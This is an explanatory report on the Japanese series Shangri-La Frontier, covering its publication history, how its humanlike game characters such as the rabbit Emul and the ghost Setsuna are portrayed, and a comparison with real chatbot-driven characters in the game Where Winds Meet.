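# Shangri-La Frontier and its humanlike game characters

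## The series, the game inside it and its computer-run characters

*Shangri-La Frontier* is a Japanese adventure series about a teenager who plays a virtual-reality game of the same name. The author, Katarina, began it as a web novel in 2017, and it has since become a manga and a television anime. Much of the action takes place inside the game, in a fantasy world that millions of players share with computer-run characters. Some of these characters, especially a talking rabbit named Emul, behave so much like people that viewers and critics have wondered what they are. In this report, "the series" means the work of fiction and "the game" means the online game inside it.

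### The premise

The story takes place in a near future where full-dive VR, a fictional form of virtual reality, lets players perceive the game world as if they were inside it. Games that still run on a screen are considered retro. Visuals have improved faster than the rest of game design, so the market has filled with rushed, glitchy products that players call trash games (*kusoge* in Japanese). The hero, Rakuro Hizutome, loves these games and plays each one until he has mastered it, including its glitches.

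After weeks on a particularly bad game he is burnt out, and the owner of his favourite game shop persuades him to try a good one for a change. He buys Shangri-La Frontier, which has 30 million registered players, and is amazed that it works. In the game he plays as Sunraku, a fighter who carries two blades and wears a bird mask and little else. Katarina took the look from players of *Dark Souls*, a real game known for its difficulty, who beat its bosses wearing only a helmet.

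In the anime, Sunraku skips the introduction and the starting town, attacks a giant snake that normally takes at least three players to kill, and runs, poisoned, to the next town, Secondil. Just before he dies, he registers a respawn point there (the place where a dead player's character returns to life). Soon afterwards he meets Lycagon the Nightslayer, one of the game's one-of-a-kind monsters, the Seven Colossi. Lycagon bites off his legs and curses him, but fighting well in a hopeless fight earns him a unique scenario, a hidden quest that opens only to players who meet special conditions. It takes him to Rabituza, the secret country of the vorpal bunnies, where Emul comes from.

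None of this puts Rakuro in danger. He can log out when he likes, and does so to go to school or play worse games. A player who dies in the game comes back at the last respawn point, having lost time, progress or perhaps some equipment. In *Sword Art Online*, the best-known Japanese story of this kind, the players cannot leave, and those who die in the game die in reality. Katarina has said that a story can be tense without a threat to life, and has pointed to real players who keep retrying the same hard passage because they enjoy it. Sunraku is one of these players, and in one training session he dies seven times in a row to a pack of monstrous dogs before he works out how they attack.

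The series is not an isekai either, although isekai were popular on the website where Katarina published. In an isekai, the hero enters another world that is real within the story, so an innkeeper he meets there is a person. An innkeeper in Shangri-La Frontier is part of a game that Rakuro bought in a shop, and the players know this. Humanlike behaviour is therefore puzzling in this series, though it would be unremarkable in an isekai.

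Katarina considered "Eldorado" and the Garden of Eden for the title before choosing Shangri-La, the monastery in James Hilton's novel *Lost Horizon* that holds the wisdom of the world. The name suited a game whose players uncover the knowledge of a lost, advanced civilisation.

### From web novel to anime

Katarina posted the novel's first chapter on 19 May 2017 on Shōsetsuka ni Narō, a site where anyone can publish fiction, and the novel is still running there. No publisher has printed it, though readers have often asked for a print edition. English-language news sometimes gets this wrong. For example, Valdez (2026), in *Crunchyroll Action Anime Hit Confirms Season 3 Release Date With New Look*, calls the source a light novel, a term for a kind of illustrated paperback.

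Ryosuke Fuji draws the manga, which started in Kodansha's *Weekly Shōnen Magazine* on 15 July 2020 and had reached 28 volumes by October 2026. It won the 2023 Kodansha Manga Award for boys' manga. In March 2026 it had 16 million copies in circulation. The Korean reporter 문 (2026) writes in *넷마블 '샹그릴라 프론티어* that the figure had passed 17 million by August, and puts the web novel's total views at a billion.

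The versions differ. Much of the early novel consists of Sunraku's private thoughts, which Fuji had to cut back in the manga until Sunraku had companions to talk to. Novel readers therefore see the early characters through his commentary, while manga readers can judge them more by their faces and speech. Other changes are trivial, such as Sunraku wearing sandals in the novel and going barefoot in the manga. Katarina, the novel's author, reviews Fuji's designs and sat in on the anime's production meetings to supply details about the world, but a scene in one version may still be absent from the others.

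The studio C2C has made two seasons of the anime, each with 25 episodes. The first ran from October 2023 to March 2024 and the second from October 2024 to March 2025. The third begins on 10 January 2027 and will run for two consecutive cours, which are Japanese television seasons of about three months each. Valdez expects at least the first half to focus on a fighting tournament in a different game, so the rabbits may not appear until later.

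The Korean company Netmarble is also making a real game based on the series, which is not out yet. It announced the game in July 2022, under a title that translates as *Shangri-La Frontier: The Seven Colossi*, and brought a playable version to the Tokyo Game Show in September 2026. 문 (2026), in *[종합] 신작 연기로 넷마블 3분기 '주춤'…2027년 13종 러시 예고* reported that in November Netmarble listed it among its 2027 releases and had nothing new planned for the rest of 2026. The game is mainly for phones, and the player builds a team of characters and switches between them in battle. It will come out first in Japan. 곽 (2026), in *[도쿄게임쇼 2026] 웹소설·애니 다음은 게임…넷마블 "샹그릴라 프론티어, 계속 성장하는 IP* reports that it will retell the main episodes of the anime's first season and add side stories not in the original. Emul's lines in the game will presumably be written in advance by a person, as game characters' lines nearly always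 have been.

### How ordinary game characters work

A non-player character, or NPC, is a character controlled by the computer rather than by a player. Shopkeepers, monsters and characters who give out quests are all NPCs.

Decades ago, a real game studio could have programmed everything the blacksmith in Secondil does in the anime's second episode. When Sunraku wants new weapons, the smith sends him to a swamp to mine ore and warns him about what comes out at night. Sunraku returns with the ore and gets a pair of daggers.

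To make such a smith, a writer composes every line he will speak, and a designer arranges the lines in a dialogue tree. The smith's greeting leads to a short menu of replies for the player, and each reply leads to another line from the smith until the branch ends. Some branches have conditions, which the program checks against stored facts about the player, such as how much ore the player is carrying and which quests are finished. If the player has enough ore, the smith offers to forge; if not, he sends the player back to the swamp. The program only compares two stored numbers, which requires no understanding of what ore is.

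Games can handle a character's feelings the same way. Many store a score for how much the character likes the player. A gift might add ten points and an insult take away twenty, and at fifty points the character switches to a friendlier set of lines. Lycagon's curse, which changes how NPCs treat Sunraku, would be easy to build like this. One entry in the list would mark him as cursed, and every villager would have a second greeting for anyone with that mark.

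In a fight, the rules are about distance and timing. A wolf might attack when the player comes within ten metres and retreat when its health falls below a fifth. Such rules produce patterns that a player like Sunraku learns by dying. They can also produce surprises. In the anime's eighth episode, he has to survive for five minutes against a tree-like sorcerer called the Aberrant Woodmage. He does, but the furious creature breaks the rules of the match and tries to kill him anyway. A designer could produce this apparent fit of temper with one instruction to attack again when the clock reaches zero.

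A dialogue tree cannot answer a remark that nobody foresaw. A player who wants to tell the smith that his daggers are ugly, or ask whether he sleeps well, will find no such option on the menu. Adding one costs money, since somebody has to write the reply and often an actor has to record it, so most NPCs get a handful of lines and repeat them. Players are used to hearing a villager greet them for the fourth time in the same words, which breaks any illusion that he is a real person.

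That moment never occurs with Emul, who follows an open conversation and acts on what she hears. Her replies are also written by a person, but Katarina needs only the ones that a particular scene calls for, while the makers of a real game with 30 million players would have to prepare for whatever any of them might say.

### A real game with chatbot characters

Some studios have recently begun using language-model NPCs instead of dialogue menus. These are characters in real games whose replies come from a chatbot rather than a stock of written lines. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a passage of writing. Typically, the studio supplies a description of the character, including his name, job and worries, and the software adds the conversation so far and the player's latest message. The model then generates the next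 reply a piece at a time, and nobody at the studio sees it before the player does.

*Where Winds Meet*, a free martial-arts game by the Chinese developer Everstone Studio, was released globally in November 2025 with characters of this kind. It is set in tenth-century China. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* (2025) puts their number at a few hundred, among thousands of NPCs. These characters depend heavily on the chatbot being switched on. De Meo recalls in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* that he could get only a few set lines out of them while reviewing the global version before launch, but that they would answer anything once it went live.

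One of them is a guard called Zhao Dali, who trains hard but doubts that there is any point in it. A patient player can talk him into a better opinion of himself, and a conversation that goes well counts towards a measure of affection, much like the scores in older games. According to De Meo, a player with the username MisterZan25 instead convinced Zhao that her character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support and eventually told him that the child had died. Zhao believed all of it. He despaired at the news that he was a father, and when he heard of the death, the chat text described him falling to the ground and crying. GamingBolt adds that the child was supposedly 25 by then, which Zhao did not question.

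The exchange is both impressive and silly. The chatbot responded to the death of a child with fitting despair, which a dialogue tree could not have done because no writer would have prepared a branch for it. But a man in Zhao's position would know whether he had ever been this woman's lover, and he would notice that a baby could not be 25 years old. The program presumably had no record of a pregnancy to check the claim against, so the model continued the story using only the conversation. Other slips seem to result from training on text from every period. For example, some characters recommend ketchup with a meal, eight or nine centuries before the first recipe for tomato ketchup.

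These conversations can affect the rest of the game. A character named Fu Lubao, who wants the player's treasure, will attack if the player calls him a "little guy" and refuses to hand it over, and players have talked other NPCs into completing quests for them. But GamingBolt notes that the chatbots don't replace the major characters or affect the main story. In the series, by contrast, an NPC like Emul travels with the hero and opens up much of the plot to him. Emul is also not a portrait of a chatbot, since Katarina had been writing the novel for more than five years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

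Zhao's tears make it easy to confuse humanlike behaviour with sentience. Humanlike behaviour is what an observer can see and hear, such as a fitting reply or an apparent mood, while sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. A program trained on human writing can produce the words of a grieving father whether or not it feels anything, and a fish may well feel pain without behaving like a person.

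## How Emul and the other rabbits are made to seem like people

Emul enters the story in manga chapter 4 and the anime's third episode. Lycagon has just killed Sunraku, who has revived at the inn in Secondil with a curse that stops him wearing armour on his body or legs. While he is complaining about it, Emul, a white rabbit in a magician's outfit, lands on his head and runs off. He takes her for a monster, then decides that a rabbit wearing clothes must be worth a rare item. He chases her to a door in an alley, where the unique scenario "Invitation from Rabituza" opens. Its recommended level is 80, and Sunraku is at level 28.

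Other players know a simpler quest that begins in much the same way. In episode 4, Rakuro reads about it on a guide site. A rabbit appears in a town, runs without speaking and leads the player to Rabituza to kill a python. A few instructions could control that rabbit. Emul also runs, but she talks almost constantly once she is through the door.

In the English subtitles collected in Yakuaru's *Shangri-La Frontier*, Emul greets Sunraku by name and praises him for taking on Lycagon despite his "great personal weakness". She then says that her "Da—" would like to speak with him, and corrects it to "our boss". The boss is Vysache, her father and the chief of the rabbits, who sent her to fetch Sunraku. She makes the same slip again in front of her father. The slip is a good touch because it suggests that she talks about him one way at home and another way to visitors, and is too excited to keep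 to the second.

Sunraku killed about fifty vorpal bunnies in episode 1 to get a pair of their knives. He tells Emul he hopes this isn't about revenge, and gets stuck at "Miss, um...". She gives him her name, then assures him that the boss is far above revenge. Sunraku wonders whether she can be AI if she can guess what he was about to ask. The guess is not hard, and a language-model NPC would probably manage it, but a dialogue tree would not, since it responds only after the player chooses a finished sentence.

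Vysache offers to train Sunraku and puts him in Emul's care (manga chapter 5, episode 4). Emul repeatedly promises to work hard and wants to begin with a tour of the palace. Sunraku would rather take a break, so she says that is a shame and shows him to an inn. When he logs back in, she describes it as waking up.

### Emul as a companion

According to the series' fan-written wiki on Fandom, Emul worries when Sunraku strays from the plan, tries to help, and often ends up going along with him. A scripted guide would typically stand still and repeat her instructions until the player came back. In episode 4, Emul instead asks Sunraku why he is leaving a palace with so much to do in it, and he explains at length about the summer crowds and the competition for mining spots. She answers "Ah, yes, indeed!" three times, which closely resembles the repeated lines that mark a character as an NPC.

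Sunraku asks Emul whether she is following any of this. She cheerfully admits that she doesn't know what most of it means, but says she will help him reach the next city if he wants to go there. She was being polite, and had worked out what he wanted without understanding why. She also recognizes when she doesn't understand something, unlike Zhao Dali, the chatbot guard in *Where Winds Meet*, who accepted the idea of a 25-year-old baby without question. When Sunraku announces that they will ignore the weak monsters and head straight for the local boss, Emul objects that this isn't much of a plan, but goes with him anyway.

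Emul dislikes it when people imitate her speech or mannerisms, especially when Sunraku does. Scripted characters can take offence too. Faeria, the heroine of the trash game that Rakuro finishes in episode 1, refuses to go anywhere if he gives her the slightest shove, and he then needs three hours to win her back. A programmer could create her sulk using the kind of affection score found in many games. A similar program for Emul could deduct points whenever the player's words matched a list of her favourite phrases, but it would also deduct points when somebody quoted her fondly or used one of the phrases by chance. To be annoyed at the right moments, Emul has to recognise the words as hers and understand that Sunraku is teasing her.

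Her alarm when other players try to hold her would be the easiest of these reactions to fake, since the program only has to detect a hand close to her and play a flinch. Her ease with strangers is more revealing. When two players squeal over her in episode 4, she remarks that one of them is very excitable, tells them her name and is about to explain how they could get her into their party. Sunraku cuts her off and claims that he was doing a ventriloquism act. Emul seems to enjoy company and mind only being handled, which is a preference about her own body. She also fails to guess that Sunraku wants to keep her a secret, which a more worldly companion might have realized.

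The strangers take a screenshot, and it spreads. According to Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* of episode 5, the screenshot sets several groups of players searching for Sunraku, and Animalia, a player obsessed with animals, demands a rabbit NPC of her own. By then Emul has shown that she can disguise herself as a human girl for four or five minutes, though her rabbit features gradually return as her magic runs out (manga chapters 8 to 10).

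Emul's first battle beside Sunraku is against the Mud Digger, a shark-headed mole that lives in a swamp (manga chapters 7 and 8, episode 5). She first hits it with a spell he didn't know she had. When he then asks her for "a big boom", she understands that he wants something stronger and boosts the spell before casting it again. A scripted companion might instead follow the player at a fixed distance and cast a spell whenever a timer allows.

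The Mud Digger then tosses him high into the air, and the fall almost always kills players who come alone. Sunraku looks for a way to save himself and finds none. Emul uses a teleport scroll to put him directly above the monster so that he can use the fall to attack it. To do this, she has to see that he is about to die, know where the monster is and realise that he would want to attack. A simple rule for rescuing falling players would most likely put him safely on the ground instead.

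### Carrots and a spellbook

Emul seems most like a person in a scene where she haggles with Sunraku, for which Fandom gives no chapter. He wants to do something his way and tries to persuade her, but she has clever answers to his arguments. She gives in when he offers her carrots, then suggests that he could also add her favourite magic book, which she has been wanting to buy, to their collection.

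An affection score could produce the behavior described up to the carrots, and a rabbit who will do anything for a carrot is also a very old joke.

The book is harder to explain that way. Sunraku never mentioned it, and Emul wanted it before the conversation started, so she has remembered a wish of her own. She has also noticed that he is in a generous mood and chosen that moment to ask. Her status screen in episode 4 shows that she has no money, which would explain why she needs him to pay. She presents the book as something for both of them, which is fair, since she casts the spells. By manga chapter 67 she has a new spellbook and uses it to bind a monster's limb with a magic chain.

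A language-model NPC could haggle like this today if its description mentioned a book it wanted. The studio would still have to make sure that the book ended up in the NPC's bag and that the NPC remembered next week who had paid for it. A writer could also script this exchange in a dialogue tree, but the tree might not cover a player who offered turnips or asked for credit. Readers see only one player make one bargain, so they cannot tell from this scene alone whether Emul could have handled a different offer.

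### Vysache, Bilac and other NPCs

Other rabbits seem like people too. In episode 4, Sunraku jokingly calls Vysache *aniki*, "big brother", as a Japanese gangster would address a senior. Vysache goes quiet, and Sunraku panics that he has chosen the wrong response, as if from a menu. But Vysache likes it. He points out that anyone who asks for his training does become his underling, and he lets Sunraku call him Vash.

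Both rabbits also respond to the curse. Sánchez (2023), in *‘Shangri-La Frontier’ Episode 3*, lists its effect on NPCs alongside the lost armour. Emul, an admirer of Sunraku, takes the marks as proof that Lycagon sees him as a fellow being and not as prey. Her father, an old gangster, asks whether Sunraku is the one that the "pup" beat up and urinated on. The two characters interpret the same marks differently, though a writer could have scripted a line for each of them.

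Vysache's presents are in character too. The first is a collar that Sunraku can't take off, which halves the experience he earns but makes each new level worth two and a half times as many points. In episode 11, Vysache sings as he hammers out upgrades to Sunraku's weapons, and Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* of the episode singles out the scene for praise. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, he turns the rabbit knives into a weapon that Sunraku is far too weak to use, so Sunraku has to go without some of his best blades until he grows stronger. This fits Vysache's earlier remark to him that the weak need hardship to grow stronger.

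Episode 11 also introduces Bilac, Emul's older sister and the blacksmith of Rabituza. Unlike the smith in Secondil, who stays in his shop and turns ore into daggers, Bilac changes her career. According to an automatically written recap, *shangri la frontier episode 22* (2024), Sunraku suggests that she become an Ancient Craftsman, and she is surprised but agrees. She later uses the lost civilisation's methods to forge him a pair of crystal-firing gauntlets. Another NPC, Aramis, is in love with her, which makes the NPCs seem more like people because his feelings have nothing to do with serving a player.

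Emul's feelings continue when the player is away. Anime News Network's review of episode 33 describes her missing Sunraku, who has spent several episodes in a different game. The reviewer guesses that she has more time to miss him than her siblings do because she has fewer duties.

According to TV Tropes, some NPCs believe Sunraku is some sort of birdman because the eyes of his bird mask move with his expressions. The game's records list the mask as equipment, so an NPC who consulted them could not be fooled. These NPCs seem to go by what they see, as people do. In episode 2, a new player named Mia makes a similar mistake when she takes him for a monster, and her friend has to point out the player name floating above him. However, a designer could also have written the NPCs' reaction as a joke for anyone who wears that mask.

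### Program or partner

Sunraku notices the AI early, in episode 2, when the smith in Secondil explains that smiths prefer to talk of "raising" a weapon, like a child. Sunraku is struck by how naturally the man talks and responds, and wonders what kind of AI the game uses. Before he can find an answer, the smith remarks that it is getting dark and warns him about the monsters.

Sunraku can see a character as both a program and a living being. As he dies in episode 3, he tells Lycagon that its creators deliberately coded its absurd strength, and concludes that somebody must be able to beat it. Moments later he warns it not to lose to anyone else first.

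Sunraku comes to treat Emul more like a person as the story goes on. At first he calls her "this thing". In episode 4 he wonders whether the game has provided her to make up for his curse, and approves of the design. When two strangers start fussing over her, he realises that he had stopped thinking of her as an NPC from a secret quest, because they had been talking the whole time. In the Mud Digger fight he scolds himself for forgetting that he has a partner, though he also feels that a real gamer shouldn't rely on a stronger NPC. Yakuaru's subtitles change from "it" to "she", but this is partly the translator's choice, since Japanese often leaves the pronoun out.

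Sunraku's affection for Emul is weak evidence about what she is. He hated Faeria, a badly written heroine, so much that he finished a terrible game just for the three minutes at the end when he could beat her up, yet he never supposed that she had a mind. He may well grow fond of Emul whether or not she has one. His surprise at how well she understands him is stronger evidence, because he has played many games and knows what their characters can usually do.

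### What happens when an NPC dies

Players come back after dying, but the rules for NPCs are less clear. In episode 3, Reiji, an experienced player, explains that most monsters respawn as new individuals after players kill them. If that applies to vorpal bunnies, the fifty that Sunraku killed never came back, and other rabbits took their places. But Reiji is talking about monsters, and nobody in the first four episodes explains what would happen if a named NPC like Emul died.

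In her first speech, Emul reasons that Sunraku must be one of the "pioneers" (the players) under divine protection, because he is standing there talking to her after meeting Lycagon. She apparently thinks only pioneers come back after death, so she may not expect to come back herself, though she could be wrong about her world's rules.

Players behave according to what the game penalizes. In episode 2, Reiji warns Mia that killing another player would put a skull in front of her name. Killing a vorpal bunny instead earns experience and, about one time in twenty, a knife. Sunraku first considers that the rabbits might resent him for the killings when one of them speaks to him, and he still keeps the knives.

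Some quests give players a reason to keep an NPC alive. In another automated recap, *shangri la frontier episode 44* (2025), an NPC called Stude charges into a battle and the players discover that they have to protect him. That doesn't necessarily mean his death would be permanent, since ordinary games have escort missions that simply fail if the character dies. Sunraku carries Emul on his shoulder into the Mud Digger's swamp without asking what would happen to her if they lost.

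## Setsuna, Wethermon and the people who built the game

According to TV Tropes, which describes the manga and the anime together, Arthur Pencilgon, a player notorious for killing other players, warns Sunraku that NPCs in this game do not come back, so Emul's death would be permanent. Sunraku then advises Emul to stay out of the coming fight with Wethermon the Tombguard, one of the Seven Colossi, and she lends him a necklace to wear in it.

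Pencilgon is an unlikely person to give this warning. In *Unite Rounds*, a trash game she and Sunraku used to play, she dragged an NPC king behind her carriage to attract enemies and tied an NPC princess to a chandelier as bait for rescuers. In Shangri-La Frontier she is second in command of the Ashura Kai, a clan of player killers. But she is planning the fight with Wethermon partly as a favour to an NPC.

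### The ghost in the grotto

Pencilgon's friends meet the NPC Setsuna of Bygone Days in the anime's thirteenth episode. On full-moon nights, glowing moss lights the walls of a cave called the Prismatic Forest Grotto, except for one dark patch that hides a passage. Pencilgon found the passage by luck while collecting items. She takes Sunraku, Emul and Oikatzo, a professional gamer and an old friend of both her and Sunraku, through it to a field of spider lilies. Setsuna is waiting there. She is transparent, and Sunraku first wonders whether she is a bug in the game.

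Setsuna says Wethermon was her dearest love. She died after what she calls a minor misunderstanding, and he has guarded her grave ever since. She doesn't resent her death, but she can't stand that he is still tied to it. He has sealed himself in with a barrier that draws on moonlight, so a crack opens only at the new moon. She asks the players to put him to rest.

Sunraku notices two things that don't belong in a medieval fantasy. In Yakuaru's subtitles, Setsuna says that Wethermon made the barrier with "a program", then changes this to "a spell that I wrote". Her clothes look to Sunraku like something from his own world. In *Shangri-La Frontier Episode 13*, MrAJCosplay compares the clothes to official lab gear and bets that she is a real person who died and got locked into the game's code.

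The game's backstory offers a less startling explanation. In episode 1, Rakuro says that a colony fleet came from space and died out but left a new society behind, and that thousands of years later people live at a roughly medieval level. The lost age is known as the Divinity, and Sunraku wonders whether Setsuna comes from it. A woman from a spacefaring colony would know what a program was and would be unlikely to dress like a villager.

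If she does, some of the game's magic is probably old technology. Setsuna says the barrier works by "inverting the coordinates" of the place where Wethermon waits, which sounds more like programming than magic. Both clues therefore make sense as part of the game's fictional history, without any secret about the real computers that run it.

### Why Pencilgon cares

Pencilgon greets the ghost Setsuna by the affectionate nickname "Set-chan" and says it has been a whole month. Sunraku and Oikatzo are astonished to see Pencilgon chatting pleasantly with an NPC, and wonder aloud whether she has regained some of her humanity. She irritably admits that Setsuna's name and backstory got her invested.

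At home, Rakuro works out what she means while his sister raves about Towa Amane, a famous fashion model who is Pencilgon in real life. *Towa* means "eternity" and *Setsuna* means "moment", yet Pencilgon lives in the moment and Setsuna has to linger for eternity. He admits that this may be a coincidence and that it is only the fiction of a game, but he supposes that the NPCs act so realistically that Pencilgon ended up comparing herself to one.

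Pencilgon recognises herself in Setsuna, as readers of novels often do with characters, and grows more attached because Setsuna remembers her and answers back. That would explain the attachment even if Setsuna feels nothing.

The rest of the Ashura Kai are not moved at all, though they have accepted the same quest and so have presumably heard the same story. Players gain experience just by encountering a Colossus, and Wethermon, unlike Lycagon, is always at a known place at a known time. The clan visits him to level up and opposes killing him. In episode 14, Pencilgon proposes attacking her own clan's hideout to deal with this.

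None of these players could tell whether Setsuna feels her loss or only has a backstory written for her. The quest needs a reason to kill Wethermon, and his dead lover's pity for him is a good one, so a writer would have given her much the same lines whether or not she could suffer. Her slip over "program" is also the kind of clue that writers plant.

Grief that served no purpose in the quest would be somewhat better evidence, and Setsuna shows a little of it. She notices that Pencilgon has brought a different group this time. Sunraku, with his two curse marks and a rabbit beside him, reminds her of someone she knew long ago, who must be dead by now. She thanks him for reviving the memory, and he doesn't know what to say. But a dialogue tree could also produce this exchange by checking for the marks and the rabbit.

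### How the fight ends

The players face Wethermon two weeks later. He is level 200, and the fight caps players at level 50. Several of his attacks kill in one hit, so the players spend most of the fight trying to stay alive until the next phase. According to TV Tropes, Sunraku keeps him busy while the other two hold back his mechanical horse, Kirin, because Wethermon becomes practically unbeatable if he combines with it. Oikatzo ties himself to Kirin's head with a whip. Sunraku steals Wethermon's sword but gives it back after finding that Wethermon is harder to fight without it.

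The third phase opens with a howl that would kill the whole party. The Ashura Kai had always thought Wethermon was a cyborg, but Sunraku has learned from Vysache that Wethermon is some kind of undead, so Pencilgon interrupts the howl with a bottle of holy water.

Wethermon has one more attack, which nobody can dodge or block. Before using it, he repeats the line "Until you surpass my ultimate, I shall not fall." Sunraku realises he has to parry it, and he defeats Wethermon before the phase's ten minutes are up. The line is both a warrior's vow and a hint about how to win, so we can't tell from it whether Wethermon means what he says. He also recognises Emul's necklace and connects it with someone named Alice, which sounds like a memory but could equally be a scripted response to the item.

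Afterwards, Setsuna reveals that she is an AI recreation of the original Setsuna, not a ghost, and that her task was to watch over Wethermon until he could pass on. With that done, she disappears, and Pencilgon cries. A last image shows Wethermon and Setsuna walking across a field of flowers, presumably into an afterlife.

This makes Setsuna artificial in two ways. In the game's story she is a copy of a woman from the lost civilisation, and in Rakuro's world she is an NPC in a commercial game, like the blacksmith in Secondil. She confesses only to being the copy. Tsukuyo Tsukuri, the game's creator, could have written that plot twist for her, so it isn't evidence of how the company's AI works, though it does count against the idea that she is a real person trapped in the code.

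It also changes the meaning of what she said in the grotto. She had spoken of her own death and lover, but the death, at least, happened to somebody else. She may have had the dead woman's memories and felt the loss as her own, or she may have been playing a part for visitors. Pencilgon was moved by her words before she could have known which was true.

Setsuna leaves Pencilgon an item and a further quest, and Pencilgon gives up killing players, mostly because it would get in the way of that quest. She does not become kinder to NPCs in general, even lifelike ones. In a later tournament in *Galaxia Heroes*, another game, she uses NPCs as involuntary suicide bombers. Their reactions are so realistic that the announcers wonder whether they will have to censor her matches. Lifelike NPCs evidently exist outside Shangri-La Frontier too.

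### The makers' quarrel

The game's main story advances only when players beat a Colossus, and nobody had done so in the year since the game opened. In the manga, the developers panic when players finally beat one. According to the publisher's summary of Fuji's *Shangri-La Frontier 6*, the victory unlocks a new chapter earlier than the developers intended, and they now have to adjust.

Tsukuri invented the full-dive system and founded Utopia Entertainment Software, which makes the game. She also created the game's world, its history and the Colossi. She spends long stretches shut away ten floors underground, behind fingerprint and retina scanners. Executive producer Ritsu Amachi's job is to make this world playable, which sometimes means weakening its monsters.

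One of them was Wethermon. In Tsukuri's history he was the greatest hero of the Divinity, and she wanted the fight to agree with the story, so she made him so strong that beating him was mathematically impossible. Amachi weakened him. After Wethermon is defeated, Tsukuri complains that it happened ten years earlier than she predicted, and blames Amachi. Amachi answers that without the change nobody could have won, which would have spoiled the fight for the players.

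Tsukuri and Amachi both have a case. A legendary warrior is less impressive if three players can kill him in the game's second year, when two of them have barely started. But Sunraku's experience supports Amachi's side. He needed 112 attempts to beat a poisonous eagle in Vysache's arena, and he kept going because he could eventually win. Tsukuri's position is also a little hard to follow, since she expected Wethermon to fall in about ten years even though she had made him unbeatable. TV Tropes does not explain how she thought this would happen.

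The timing is not entirely Amachi's fault either. The plan was for players to defeat the Colossi in a set order over several years, starting with Ctarnidd, a giant octopus, but none of the designers, including Tsukuri, added anything to enforce that order. Sunraku's party didn't cheat, so the company can't reverse the result without an outcry and has to rework the coming story instead.

Anibase's *Ritsu Amachi*, a profile that users can edit, adds that the two women end up wrestling on the floor like small children. It also says that Amachi previously worked on Faeria Chronicle Online, the trash game whose heroine Rakuro hated, and could not fix its many problems by herself. If that is right, she has good reason to worry about releasing a game that is no fun.

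Sakai Tsukuyogi, their colleague, tries to settle their disagreements. The work is so stressful that he takes stomach medicine. When he hears that Wethermon has fallen and that Amachi has already gone to see Tsukuri, he finds he has run out of the medicine.

The quarrel gives some idea of how the makers regard an NPC. Tsukuri talks about Wethermon as a fallen hero with a past, while Amachi treats him as an opponent whose numbers she can change. But Tsukuri may not see him as an inhabitant of the game world, because she also planned for players to kill him, though at a later point, and she complains about the damage to her story rather than any harm to him. In these accounts of the argument, neither woman calls the NPCs programs or inhabitants.

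### How the NPCs work and what they know

The anime credits Tsukuri with full-dive VR, which lets players stand in a field of spider lilies with Setsuna but doesn't explain how she decides what to say. The word "AI" doesn't help much either, because the characters use it for almost anything a computer controls. In episode 1, the owner of the game shop complains about the "miserable ally AI" in Faeria Chronicle Online. In episode 14, Sunraku mentions an AI that takes over the spare body a glitch gives him in a fighting game. When he calls Emul an AI, he may mean only that a computer controls her.

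The closest thing to a technical explanation is Sunraku's theory about how the headset affects players' minds. Each Colossus gives off an aura that frightens even veterans, and he later suggests that the headset causes this fear by sending subtle signals to the brain. In the manga, Ctarnidd seems to have the opposite effect, leaving players unafraid and tempted to attack. The makers don't confirm the theory. If he is right, players' feelings in the game may be unreliable evidence, though nobody suggests that the headset made Pencilgon fond of Setsuna.

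TV Tropes covers the manga past the end of the anime's second season but gives no explanation, from either the manga or the web novel, of how the NPCs think. The novel is further along than both adaptations, so it may contain an explanation that manga readers have not reached.

The NPCs also give no sign of knowing that their world is a game, although players talk about it in front of them all the time. In episode 12, Emul admires Oikatzo's female character, and Sunraku starts to explain that "the player" is a man. He gives up and tells her that a person can look like a woman and have the soul of a man, and Emul concludes that life holds many mysteries. In the same episode, Sunraku grumbles in front of Bilac about having to manage the rabbits' "affection levels" and describes a dating game that ended with every girl leaving for a pizzeria in Italy, and Bilac asks what he is talking about.

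A comic short after episode 6 is more direct. Sunraku is trying to remove the game's limits on how food tastes to players, and tells Emul that this might not make sense to "an NPC like you". He then rephrases it as a limit on pioneers' tongues. She accepts this and worries that he will overeat, without asking what an NPC is. The shorts are mostly jokes, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the main episodes, where Emul either doesn't question gaming terms or interprets them in a way that makes sense in her world.

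Setsuna knows more than Emul does. She understands that at least one spell is a program and that she is an artificial copy. But both facts belong to the game's fictional history, and she could know them without suspecting that a company wrote that history or that Pencilgon logs out when she leaves the grotto.

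## How the creators, critics and readers have spoken of the characters

Katarina has said more about where the game's world came from than about how its NPCs think. His fullest account is in Bolts's *Shangri-La Frontier Cheat Codes*, an interview that he and Ryosuke Fuji gave Anime News Network at the Anime NYC convention in 2024. He first developed the story as a fantasy where everything was real, like an isekai, then moved it into a VR game. He worked out the towns and their culture before he asked what kind of player would explore them.

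In a fantasy like that, the talking rabbits would have been a people with a country. Once the world became a game, they had to be NPCs, but Katarina didn't need to make them any less human. That may be partly why Emul has a father she is proud of and Bilac can be persuaded to change careers. He doesn't say which characters, if any, date from the first version, so Emul could be a later invention. But in Nerds and Beyond's *‘Shangri-La Frontier’ Creators Dive Into the World of ShanFro at Anime NYC*, he says that he decides what kind of world it is and then creates a character who fits it, so an NPC made this way has a place in the world before she has a role in a quest.

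If anything, the remark suggests that the game's world isn't secretly real, since Katarina abandoned a version in which everything was real.

### Pebbles and rabbits

One reason for the change appears in an earlier conversation, K MANGA's *Special Talk with Katarina [Shangri-La Frontier] and Fujino Omori* (2020). Katarina tells Omori, who writes the fantasy series *Is It Wrong to Try to Pick Up Girls in a Dungeon?*, that he had been reading a lot of fantasy online when stories about VR caught his attention, and that he loved the idea of a player who could die over and over. He doesn't mention the earlier fantasy version there, but the two accounts fit together, because a hero in a real world could not lose to the same poisonous eagle 111 times.

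Katarina also says he never wants Sunraku to waver from working "strictly within the game", however powerful the enemy. This is about the hero's attitude and doesn't settle what the NPCs are, though he would find that attitude hard to maintain if the rabbits turned out to be people in the ordinary sense.

Katarina apparently enjoys inventing monsters and items most, more than writing characters, and he posts background material that will never appear in the main story. He jokes that he would almost rather write detailed descriptions of random pebbles than work on the characters. Omori tells him that he seems to be creating an entire world rather than a single story. This interest in detail is probably one reason the talking rabbits have a family.

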